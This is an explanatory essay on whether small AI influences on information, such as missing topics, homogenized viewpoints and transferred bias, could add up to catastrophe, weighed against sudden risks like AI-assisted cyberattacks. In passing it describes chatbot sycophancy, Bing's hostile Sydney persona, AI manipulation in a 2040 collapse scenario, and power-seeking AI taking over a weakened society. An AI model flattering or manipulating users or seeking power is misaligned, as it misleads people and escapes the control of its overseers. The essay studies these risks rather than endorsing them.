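# How small AI influences on information could add up: viewpoint diversity, agenda-setting, and slow versus sudden risks

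## What AI-mediated information is, and what makes a risk gradual or acute

AI-mediated information is information that reaches people after an AI system has selected, summarized, written or edited it. Examples include a chatbot's answer to a tax question, the summary at the top of a page of search results, and an email that a program has reworded for its sender. Any one of these probably has very little effect on any one reader. Researchers disagree about whether many slight effects can add up to serious harm, and about how much attention that possibility deserves compared with the sudden catastrophes that AI might also cause.

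Suppose a tenant hears that her city may cap rents, and she asks a chatbot whether rent caps work. Two of the answer's five paragraphs discuss new construction, one discusses repairs, one discusses which tenants gain, and the last suggests other policies. She then searches for the local proposal and reads the AI summary above the links. Later she drafts a post for a neighbourhood group, saying that her rent rose by a fifth this year and the city should cap it, and asks the chatbot to improve the draft. She publishes the chatbot's version, which says that rising rents are hard on many residents and that a cap might bring relief, though its effect on housing supply also matters.

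None of this need be false, and she may well have learned something. Still, small influences could have entered in three places. The first is the choice of topics. Construction came up twice and eviction never did. A topic's prominence in what people read, or in what a model writes, is its salience. The second is the number of different claims. Economists and tenants' groups disagree about what caps do, and a four-line summary may have room for only one of their positions. Epistemic diversity is the range of different claims, viewpoints and ways of inquiry available to a population, and how evenly they are represented. Homogenization is the process by which outputs, or the people who use them, become more alike. The third place is the lean of the text. Her post began as a demand and became more tentative. If the tentative position stays with her as an opinion, that is bias transfer, the passing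 of a model's systematic lean or error to the people who use it.

These can occur separately. An answer can treat both sides of the construction question fairly without mentioning eviction. A chatbot can also give every tenant in the city the same balanced text, which still reduces the variety of arguments in circulation.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) estimates how Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, shifts the opinion in posts that it edits, then simulates how opinions would spread through real social networks if some members used such editing. In the simulations, the more the edits leaned one way on a topic, the further the long-run average opinion moved in that direction. Real people may be less easily swayed than the simulated ones.

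### How a chatbot comes to write what it writes

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. To write, it draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers train the model by running it on an enormous body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that during training the parameters come to hold a vast amount of information about the world, which users can later retrieve by asking questions.

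A model with only this training is called a base model. Given the tenant's question, it might continue with an answer or with four more questions like it, because its training text contains both patterns. It will tend to write readily about subjects that people wrote about often.

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers adjust the model's parameters to make its answers more like examples of good ones. Usually they also have people or other models rate competing answers, then adjust the parameters again to make highly rated kinds of answer more probable. If the raters prefer cautious answers, the model becomes more cautious with every user.

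Retrieval means giving a model documents found by search and having it answer from them. The model's parameters don't change, because the documents are only added to the text that the model continues. AI summaries in search results typically rely on some version of this. The answer then depends heavily on the search step. If the search returns four articles about construction and none about eviction, the summary will probably be about construction. A topic can therefore be missing because of the training text, the raters' preferences or the ranking of documents, and the person reading the answer can't easily tell which.

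### How many people it reaches

Few people deliberately go to a chatbot for news. In an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 15% of US adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% said they never do and 1% said chatbots are their preferred way to get news (Haner 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use worldwide at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Use is higher among the young (17% in the youngest age group, 5% in the oldest) and among people who already follow the news closely.

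In search, by contrast, the same August survey found that 77% of US adults come across AI summaries at least sometimes and 59% do so often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025 (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy notes that part of the increase may come from people getting better at noticing the summaries. A February survey asked about reading the summaries rather than just seeing them, and six in ten adults said they read them (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

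The low figures for news also understate how often people ask chatbots about public issues. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024. In the six countries with earlier data, only 9% had used it for news. But a tenant who asks a chatbot whether rent caps work would naturally call that researching a topic or getting advice, and respondents reported both of those uses more often than news.

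Many people who get news from chatbots often read the answer without opening the original source. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Only 4% of respondents, fewer than half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the source. These figures are self-reported, so the true rate could be lower or higher.

AI writing help is less widespread. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that 51% of Americans never use AI to write, down from 60% the previous August, and 17% use it at least weekly, up from 12%. By April 2026, according to YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 30% had used AI to summarize text, 24% to draft or proofread, and 20% to write an email.

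People who avoid all of these tools still encounter their output. The tenant's neighbours, for example, read her improved post without having asked a chatbot anything. Chavda and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection program over 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026, and 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. That figure is an estimate, because such detectors look for telltale words and phrases, and they miss some AI writing and flag some human writing.

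### Agenda-setting and the 1968 election

People worried about missing topics long before chatbots. Agenda-setting is influence over which topics people think about and find important, rather than what they think of those topics. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about." McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) tested the idea with data from the 1968 US presidential campaign.

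Between 18 September and 6 October 1968, they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They drew the voters at random from those in five precincts who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, because such voters seemed the most open to campaign information. Interviewers asked each voter which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. The researchers also collected political coverage from the five newspapers, two news magazines and two television networks that supplied nearly all of the town's political news. They sorted the coverage and the answers into the same 15 categories, and separated major news items from minor ones by length and position. A television story, for example, counted as major if it led the broadcast or ran for 45 seconds or more.

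Then they compared the weight the media gave each main issue with the weight voters gave it. The correlation was +.967 for major items and +.979 for minor items, on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

Those correlations are unusually high for social science, but they compare voters as a group with the media as a group, so they do not show that a person who read more about law and order worried more about it. The number of issues was also small. The paper's breakdown of coverage names five (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and if the main correlation rests on five points, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from roughly .58 to just under 1. Voters' priorities also correlated much more strongly with the major items in the *New York Times* (.96) than with those in *Time* and *Newsweek* (.30).

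The harder problem is determining what caused the correlation. Coverage may have shaped what voters cared about, or editors may have printed what they knew their readers cared about. Voters and editors may also have both reacted to the Vietnam War and to unrest in the cities, without having much effect on each other.

McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting, but argued that the other explanations were less plausible. Hardly any voters saw the candidates in person, so most could follow the campaign only through the media or through friends who had followed the media. Earlier research had found that journalists and their audiences differ sharply over what counts as news, so journalists were unlikely to have matched voters' priorities almost perfectly by guessing them. Five of the nine news sources were national, and none of the others came from Chapel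 Hill, where the voters lived. The researchers also checked whether voters who leaned towards a candidate simply echoed the news about that candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own side. This evidence makes media influence the likelier explanation, but it does not measure the size of that influence, which requires experiments that randomly assign people different coverage.

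With chatbots, it is, if anything, harder to tell which way the influence runs. If users' concerns matched the emphasis of a chatbot's answers, the answers might have shaped the concerns, but the users also chose the questions, and the model learned its emphasis from text that people wrote. The 1968 voters mostly took in whatever the news covered, whereas the tenant brought her own topic and the chatbot listed the things about rent caps that seemed worth considering. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) described a field that had expanded from the salience of issues to the salience of their attributes, meaning the features of an issue that coverage emphasizes. For AI-mediated information, the attributes may well matter more, except when someone just asks for the latest news, as 35% of those who use chatbots for news do, according to the Reuters Institute.

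### Four properties of a harm

Discussions of AI risk often sort harms into gradual and acute. Gradual harm builds up over years from many small effects, usually spread over many people. Acute harm is severe and comes from a single event or a short run of events. The labels are useful, but each combines several properties that can vary separately: how fast the harm arrives, how many people it reaches, how severe it is for each person, and whether anyone can undo it.

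The last of these is the easiest to misjudge, because slow harms seem to leave time for repair but sometimes don't. Over several generations, families around the Copper River delta in Alaska stopped speaking Eyak and took up other languages, eventually mostly English. No single day would have justified an alarm. Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker, died in 2008. Learners can still study Eyak from recordings and a dictionary, but the parts of the language that nobody recorded are lost.

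A blackout is the opposite case. On 14 August 2003, cascading failures in the power grid cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, most of them within minutes. Most had power again within a couple of days. For the region, the blackout was sudden, very widespread and almost entirely recoverable. But some people died because of it, so whether the harm was recoverable also depends on whether one considers a person or the region.

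An influence can also be widespread without affecting anyone severely. Suppose a lean in AI answers leads one voter in 200 to switch from one candidate to the other. Nobody has suffered much, and the voters who switched would probably deny that anything had happened to them. But the margin between the candidates has moved by one percentage point, which is enough to decide a close election. In this subject, "small" usually means small for each person, and the total effect may still be large. Multiplying the effect by the number of people can also mislead, since the same one-point shift would not change the result of a landslide.

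A slow cause can produce a sudden harm, so it matters whether "gradual" describes the cause or the harm. In the election example, the lean may influence voters for years before the result arrives in one night. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a similar combination in her accumulative hypothesis, on which many lesser AI harms could weaken a society until a trigger causes collapse.

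## The view that small influences can add up to catastrophe

Several groups of researchers think AI could do lasting damage on the largest scale without a single dramatic failure. They agree more about the cause, a long series of modest harms, than about the outcome. Some describe a weakened society that collapses when a shock arrives. Others expect humans to permanently lose influence over economies, governments and culture, without any collapse. Still others describe a public life that becomes poorer and more confused but could recover. Evidence for one outcome may do little to support another.

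### From small disruptions to collapse

People who study AI's dangers have tended to treat social harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, separately from existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google to warn about AI, said in 2023 that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI's social harms, and that hers were not "existentially serious."

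Kasirzadeh (2024) rejects that separation in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Her accumulative hypothesis is that social harms could themselves build up to an unrecoverable collapse. She contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, in which the catastrophe is a single abrupt event, as the philosopher Toby Ord's definition requires.

She takes the steps from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. Suppose an AI summary wrongly reports that a mid-sized bank is running out of cash. This is the perturbation, the small disturbance that starts the process. It spreads through linked systems as other AI tools repeat the summary, trading programs sell the bank's shares and depositors move their money. The central bank steps in and the bank survives, but resilience has fallen. Reserves are smaller, and fewer people will believe officials the next time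 they say that deposits are safe. After enough episodes like this, the system may pass a critical threshold, beyond which it no longer returns to its earlier state after a shock. Then a rumour that everyone would once have ignored can be the trigger that starts a run on every bank in the country.

No episode before the last one is a catastrophe, and each recovery would look like evidence that the system works. Kasirzadeh expects these partial recoveries. She compares the process to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total. She also thinks that harms spread from one part of society to another, and that some of them reinforce themselves. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

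### A collapse in 2040

To illustrate how the harms could combine, Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. AI assistants help people make decisions and keep them company, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet. Deepfakes (convincing fabricated recordings) and false stories have become so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Assistants steadily influence what people believe, adjusting to each person's responses, and each manipulation makes the next one easier. Propaganda plays on existing prejudices and supplies synthetic evidence for them, so each person may end up in a bubble tailored to them.

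Besides holding false beliefs, people can hardly tell synthetic documents from authentic ones, so the institutions that used to settle factual disputes lose much of their authority. Private life had offered some protection because people could trust messages from those they knew, but by 2040 a message that seems to come from a friend may be a good imitation.

By this point in the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and mass surveillance is almost universal. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people suspicious of the authorities and of one another, which hinders every attempt to restore order. Governments absorbed in their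 own crises can't organize a joint response, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilization may never recover.

Distrust is important in this scenario because it helps turn a disaster that societies could probably repair into one they can't. But much of the manipulation is deliberate, including the deepfakes and targeted propaganda. A chatbot that tells a tenant about construction twice and never mentions eviction is a much weaker influence, and nothing in the scenario shows how millions of such answers would produce the same distrust.

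Kasirzadeh writes that in a fragile society "a modest perturbation could trigger cascading failures," but the trigger in the scenario is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be terrible for a healthy society too. That makes it hard to tell how much of the final damage comes from the slow erosion and how much from the attack.

The threshold is the least definite part of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh leaves its value to later work, and suggests that researchers could set it from historical trends, risk assessments and expert consensus, and update it regularly. The models of the feedback also still have to be built and validated. Until then, ten years without a catastrophe could mean that society is absorbing AI well or that it is close to collapse. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that the process is too complex to track by arguing that taking the complexity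 seriously is an advantage, because it lets regulators monitor how harms combine and look for early warnings. That is a good reason to collect the data, but regulators would still need to know which readings are dangerous.

Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that a collapse might not be permanent, since humanity has survived the collapse of civilizations before. She argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread fast, but it does little to show that the harm would be permanent. World output was back above its 2019 level by 2021, and airlines carried vaccines as well as the virus. She concludes, fairly modestly, that there is "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one.

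### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people have lost their influence over how society runs and can't get it back. This could happen without any collapse, while the economy is growing quickly and crime is low.

The argument starts from the premise that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well today. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the fact that these systems can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has reason to educate them and to avoid driving them to revolt. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues write that this protection is hard to recognize "because we have never seen its absence."

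The closest existing example of a government that doesn't depend on its citizens may be a rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or similar income and relies less on taxes. Such states can be less responsive to the public. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens even less. This could happen without any AI system plotting it. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't, states fear falling behind their rivals, and each replacement of people with AI may look sensible at the time.

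Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say in what happens. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world, so good institutions can apparently survive an income that doesn't depend on taxpayers. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and relies on them as workers, officials and soldiers. No state has yet been able to do without both its citizens' taxes and their work, so we don't know whether good institutions would survive that.

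### Why culture might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, practices, values, art and media, so most AI-mediated information falls under it. They treat culture as evolving, with ideas and customs competing as people copy some and drop others. Until now, ideas have needed people to carry them, which has protected people in two ways. A useful recipe or a good way of settling quarrels tended to spread because the communities that had it did well. Harmful ideologies spread too, but those that ruined their followers eventually had too few left. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, praises this point and restates it in economic terms, saying that cultural evolution has had to stay among ideas that keep people productive, and therefore alive.

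AI systems can now write, recommend, summarize and read text. If they became the main authors and audience, an idea could spread because models process and repeat it easily, regardless of its effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, slips into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the personality spread partly because models reproduce it so easily.

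A separate worry is that AI systems could test and refine a conspiracy theory much faster than people learn to resist it. Societies took decades to become wary of spam email, online radicalization and addictive games.

Human culture could be both lively and marginal, so its liveliness wouldn't refute this view. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

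The argument depends most on AI systems replacing people in the spread of ideas. When a model summarizes the news, a person still reads the summary, so an idea that spreads this way still needs people to accept it and survive it. That old protection disappears fully only when AI systems can keep ideas going among themselves. The Sydney case falls well short of that. People shared the conversations because other people found them fascinating, and AI companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent the behaviour.

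*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, suggests how influence could shift before AI replaces people. People will probably compete with others who use AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If AI users work faster, and the values in their output differ systematically from those in unaided work, their output can crowd out unaided work while humans still hold every job. The tenant's softened post about rent caps is a small example of such output. The effect would matter only if the difference in values were consistent across many users and competition rewarded the work that reflects it, and researchers can check both conditions.

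*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues assume unhindered technological progress, when societies shape and obstruct how technology develops. The 2040 scenario doesn't depend much on this assumption, because disinformation and cyberattacks don't require AI to surpass people at everything. Gradual disempowerment depends on it more, because laws, unions and customers could keep people in roles that machines are able to fill. Kulveit and colleagues favour some such measures but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that held back would fall behind countries that didn't.

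They don't expect one institution to fix the problems of another, either. If AI-made propaganda alarmed voters, they might ask the state to control it. The state would then have more power over what its citizens can say, so the problem would have moved from culture to government.

Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, would rather leave the problem to future well-behaved AI systems. Kulveit's essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* lists this among the common ways of setting the argument aside. The original paper replies that every AI system can follow its instructions faithfully while the companies and governments giving those instructions drift away from what people want. Honest AI advisers would still help, because they could warn people about this drift. The remaining disagreement is about whether people would still have the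 power to act on the warning.

### Damage to the ability to respond

In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) see the main danger as damage to humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. The paper's 30 authors include Kasirzadeh, as well as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Gordon Pennycook.

They describe three mechanisms. The first is persuasion, which includes deliberate manipulation and unintended effects such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The second is cognitive offloading, in which people hand mental work to a machine and may lose some of their ability to do it. The third is the feedback loop, in which AI output changes people or data, which then change later AI output. Yang and colleagues think such loops are already making ideas more alike and might also split people into separate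 camps. Both could happen together if people grew more similar within each camp.

The mechanisms could also strengthen one another. Suppose the tenant stops reading council documents because the chatbot summarizes them well. She gets less practice at spotting weak arguments, so a slanted summary is more likely to persuade her. She then posts what she took from it, and her post becomes training text for a later model. Every statement involved might be true. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that homogenization would matter even if every homogenized statement were accurate, because people would have fewer perspectives from which to criticize accepted views.

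Researchers have better evidence for parts of this chain than for the whole. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized trials in which AI help made people less persistent and worse at working unaided, which supports the step about lost practice. The paper also notes that there is little evidence on how gradual AI risks will play out. Trials with individuals can't show how a society would respond as its members lost a skill.

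The most ambitious claim in Yang and colleagues concerns every other danger. Humanity's ability to handle "AI and non-AI risks alike" may depend on how well its institutions withstand this kind of damage, so they urge action before that ability erodes. (They also think that AI could improve public knowledge enormously, though not by default.)

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a more explicit account of how erosion could make other harms worse. A polycrisis is a set of crises that aggravate one another. Bales argues that AI may plausibly cause several distinct harms, that these may interact, and that the total may be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. On this view, if disinformation alone would do two units of damage and cyberattacks alone three, together they would do far more than five.

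To support this view, Bales looks for harms that weaken a society's general ability to respond. Inequality can breed unrest, repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, and rich people may be too well protected from the damage to do much about it. Bales includes disinformation because people who distrust every source, or who live in separate information bubbles, will struggle to agree that a problem exists, let alone what to do about it.

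Catastrophe might then follow if a small group gained extreme and lasting power, or if people handed over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer control society's direction. Bales adds that power-seeking AI systems would find it easier to take over a society in this condition. So someone who fears only a sudden takeover still has a reason to care about slow erosion, if that erosion does make takeover easier.

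Bales concentrates on what could go wrong and largely sets aside benefits and corrections. Interactions can reduce harm, for example when a dramatic accident leads to regulation that prevents others. Bales also accepts that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far. Bales defends this focus by comparing it to the work of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without arguing that it will. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't establish how likely they are, because that depends partly on the benefits and corrections the model leaves out.

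Bad public information probably also harms a society's response to some dangers more than others. Researchers had COVID-19 vaccines ready within a year of identifying the virus, while the public argued bitterly about the pandemic. Persuading people to take the vaccines was much harder, and in the United States uptake differed sharply between Democrats and Republicans. Bad information may disrupt work that a few thousand specialists can do less than work that needs millions of people to cooperate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends judging information disorder by its effect on coordination and emergency response, because the quantity of synthetic content is a poor measure of harm.

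### Whether public life could recover

Much of the writing on gradual harm is about damage well short of catastrophe. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) is about institutions that become worse at processing and responding to what the public tells them. A city council might receive 4,000 comments on its rent cap, nearly all in the same polished style, and be unable to identify the residents who are about to lose their homes. It might then pass a bad law, but it could repeal it two years later. In *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) warn that hidden influences from AI development could have dangerous results, which "we may reverse by early interventions."

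This ending is the easiest to believe because it requires neither a trigger nor the replacement of people. For the same reason, it gives the least support to the idea that slow harms could rival extinction. Anyone who argues that a poorer public life would lead to a permanent loss has to explain why people wouldn't notice the damage and correct it. Information differs from most other things that AI might harm because people need it to notice damage. When a factory poisons a river, people find out from laboratory tests, newspapers and neighbours. If the newspapers and the neighbours' knowledge have themselves deteriorated, the warning may come late or not at all. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about disempowerment, which "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction."

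Societies have nonetheless recovered from severe and lasting damage to public information. Portugal lived under dictatorship and press censorship for more than four decades, yet it held free elections a year after the regime fell in April 1974. The regime had depended on its army, however, and officers tired of fighting its colonial wars overthrew it. If machines did the soldiers' work, a future government might not face that check.

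## The view that sudden catastrophes deserve priority

People who want to put sudden catastrophes first are concerned that such events could leave nobody alive to repair the damage, or leave the survivors unable to. Slow harms can leave recovery possible. Portugal, for example, regained a free press after more than forty years without one. People who hold this view needn't regard slow harms as trivial, but because money and attention are limited, they would direct them first to dangers that could arrive within a week.

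### Decisive moments and permanent losses

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) focuses on the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, an irreversible collapse, or a failed society with no way out. He excludes even terrible "new dark ages" because people might recover from them. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, but stresses that the figure is rough and open to revision. Ord says that such a catastrophe must be a single event, "the decisive moment of human history," in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes and disagrees with.

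A decisive moment can still have a slow cause. A government might tighten its surveillance for thirty years, and the decisive moment would be the day revolt became impossible, which might look like any other day. Ord thinks climate change may threaten humanity, but he expects the dangers from new technologies to be more like nuclear weapons, which came from an unpredictable breakthrough, belong to a handful of powerful actors and could do their damage abruptly. Climate change is the sum of small effects from everyone's choices. Chatbots' influence on public debate fits that description fairly well, so it may be an exception even if Ord is right about AI in general.

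An older argument, made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Existential Risks* (2002), gives permanent losses special weight. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He considered a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years horrific but "endurable," because humanity could eventually recover. He treats permanent losses differently partly because extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, while a terrible war harms one generation and perhaps several after it. Bostrom notes that how much this adds to the harm depends on whether and how steeply one discounts future benefits. He also expects the world to spend too little on prevention, since a country that pays to reduce the risk of extinction protects all the countries that don't.

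*Democratising Risk*, a critique of this field, calls such definitions "techno-utopian." It objects to treating the failure to realize an enormous future value as a catastrophe, one whose avoidance can justify exceptional measures. Someone who rejects that way of thinking can still fear extinction, because it would kill eight billion people. But without the vast future in the calculation, extinction is no longer so much worse than everything else, and a slow harm that spoils billions of lives comes closer to being as bad.

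Bostrom was concerned about slow dangers as well as sudden ones. His 2002 paper distinguishes "bangs," which are sudden extinctions, from "whimpers," in which an advanced civilization gradually and irrevocably loses what people value. (Its other two categories are "crunches," in which humanity survives but never develops much further, and "shrieks," in which it develops into something narrow and mostly undesirable.) He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but wanted long-term strategy to take one kind of whimper seriously. In that scenario, digital minds copy themselves almost instantly and compete for resources. Those that use some of their resources for play, or for anything else that people value but that earns nothing, lose ground to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument about competition more than twenty years later. Bostrom added that a whimper might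 take a very long time to play out, but that choices made soon might determine whether it happens.

### Two acute dangers in autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks within months. Software makers then issued security fixes at record rates, but on 22 September the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

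Nine weeks later, on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on computer security, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that security professionals had designed to test defences, and ran it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to better ones. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the agency, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI let them attack faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

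The other danger hasn't yet done any known damage. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased models, both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the flaws don't affect the newer US standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers.

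Both events are useful examples because they show how quickly a predicted acute danger can become real, and because people have had to respond to them. Neither comes close to the kind of catastrophe Ord describes.

### Learning from mistakes

Societies mostly learn about safety from accidents. When investigators trace a plane crash to a cracked part, for example, airlines replace that part in every plane of the same type. Bostrom argues that existential risks offer "no opportunity to learn from errors," so people have to anticipate the danger and pay to prevent it before it happens. He also doubts that people's instincts are much help, because humans have long experience of epidemics, earthquakes and hostile neighbours but none of a disaster that ends the species.

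Ord gives an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962 an American warship dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The crew had been out of radio contact and didn't know whether war had begun. The temperature on board was above 45°C and men were fainting. The captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer, whose consent he needed, agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough to fire it. B-59 happened to carry the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord puts the chance that the crisis as a whole would have led to nuclear war at between 10 and 50 percent.

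But nothing did go off, and people can learn from a near miss. The following year, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate in a crisis. They could have learned much more if American leaders had known about the torpedo on B-59, or that the Soviets had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba to use against an invasion fleet. People can learn from near misses as they would from accidents only when accurate accounts reach those who make decisions. This is one reason someone who cares only about sudden catastrophes might still worry about the quality of information.

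A more basic reply is that slow losses can also be permanent, and permanence is what rules out a second chance. Nobody can go back and record the missing parts of Eyak. Speed still matters, because a slow loss leaves time to change course before it becomes permanent, whereas Arkhipov had only one conversation in which to act. How much that time helps depends on whether anyone would use it.

### Time to correct a slow harm

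People have sometimes made good use of the time that slow risks allow. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, and the layer is now slowly recovering.

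A slant in AI answers might be easier to correct than one spread across a thousand newspapers. If a company learned that its chatbot almost never mentions eviction when tenants ask about rent caps, it could adjust the model or the search step, and millions of users would get different answers within weeks, though the opinions they had already formed wouldn't change. On this view, it makes sense to watch slow harms, fix them as they become visible, and save scarce effort for dangers that can't be fixed as they emerge.

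Climate change is the obvious counterexample, because scientists have warned about it for decades and emissions have continued. Ord writes that some level of catastrophe is now assured. The main reply to the argument is that a warning helps only if the institutions that would heed it still work. The ozone treaty needed scientists whom governments believed, newspapers that reported the findings and voters who cared. A gradual harm to information could weaken all of these. Warnings about that harm would also have to reach people partly through search summaries and chatbots, which might shorten them and leave out the worrying part.

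Kulveit and colleagues, who share this worry, propose measuring how much influence people are losing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, largely agrees with them but finds the proposal insufficient. He asks what anyone would do if the measurements showed a problem.

He also distinguishes the moment when people die from the earlier moment when they can no longer realistically prevent it. One researcher he quotes thought that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away, but that extinction would take ten to twenty. If so, the most convincing warnings would come after people had lost the ability to prevent extinction.

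This reply is a good reason not to wait for unmistakable damage, but it doesn't make every slow harm urgent. If everyone's work emails come to sound the same, people can probably deal with that in ten years. Waiting is much riskier when the harm weakens people's ability to correct it, as it would if AI summaries made it hard to find out what a government has done, or if officials could no longer tell what the public wants.

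### Tests and owners

Acute dangers are also easier to work on, because people can often test for them and someone is responsible for responding. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, builds simulated networks and tests whether models can break into them. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models recently solved the hardest of these, in which the testers had planted no flaws. On 1 December the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by telling organizations to reassess their risk, connect fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

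The cryptography case was similar. Anthropic and OpenAI test what their models can do to cryptography before release, so that defenders have time to act. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

It is hard to imagine anything like this for the tenant's chatbot. Nobody has agreed on how many paragraphs about construction are too many, or on how similar a city's rent-cap posts can become before somebody should intervene, and no agency would handle a report of either problem. Researchers can measure which topics a model leaves out, but the measurements are less useful when nobody knows what result would be bad. A funder choosing between a better hacking test and a healthier public debate can at least tell whether the money produced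 the test.

That convenience can mislead, because a problem that is easy to measure may not be the one that matters most. Also, if acute dangers already have agencies, tests and budgets, additional money or another researcher might achieve more on a problem that nobody is responsible for. This depends on how adequate the existing work is, and the autumn's attacks suggest that making someone responsible for a danger is not enough to prevent it.

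The owners also control only part of what they are responsible for. Anthropic and OpenAI can update their own systems, but every bank, hospital and town council will have to update its own. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses. No single decision to put off replacing an old server was a disaster, but much of the vulnerability to a sudden attack built up over years of such decisions, until attackers had an easy way to exploit it.

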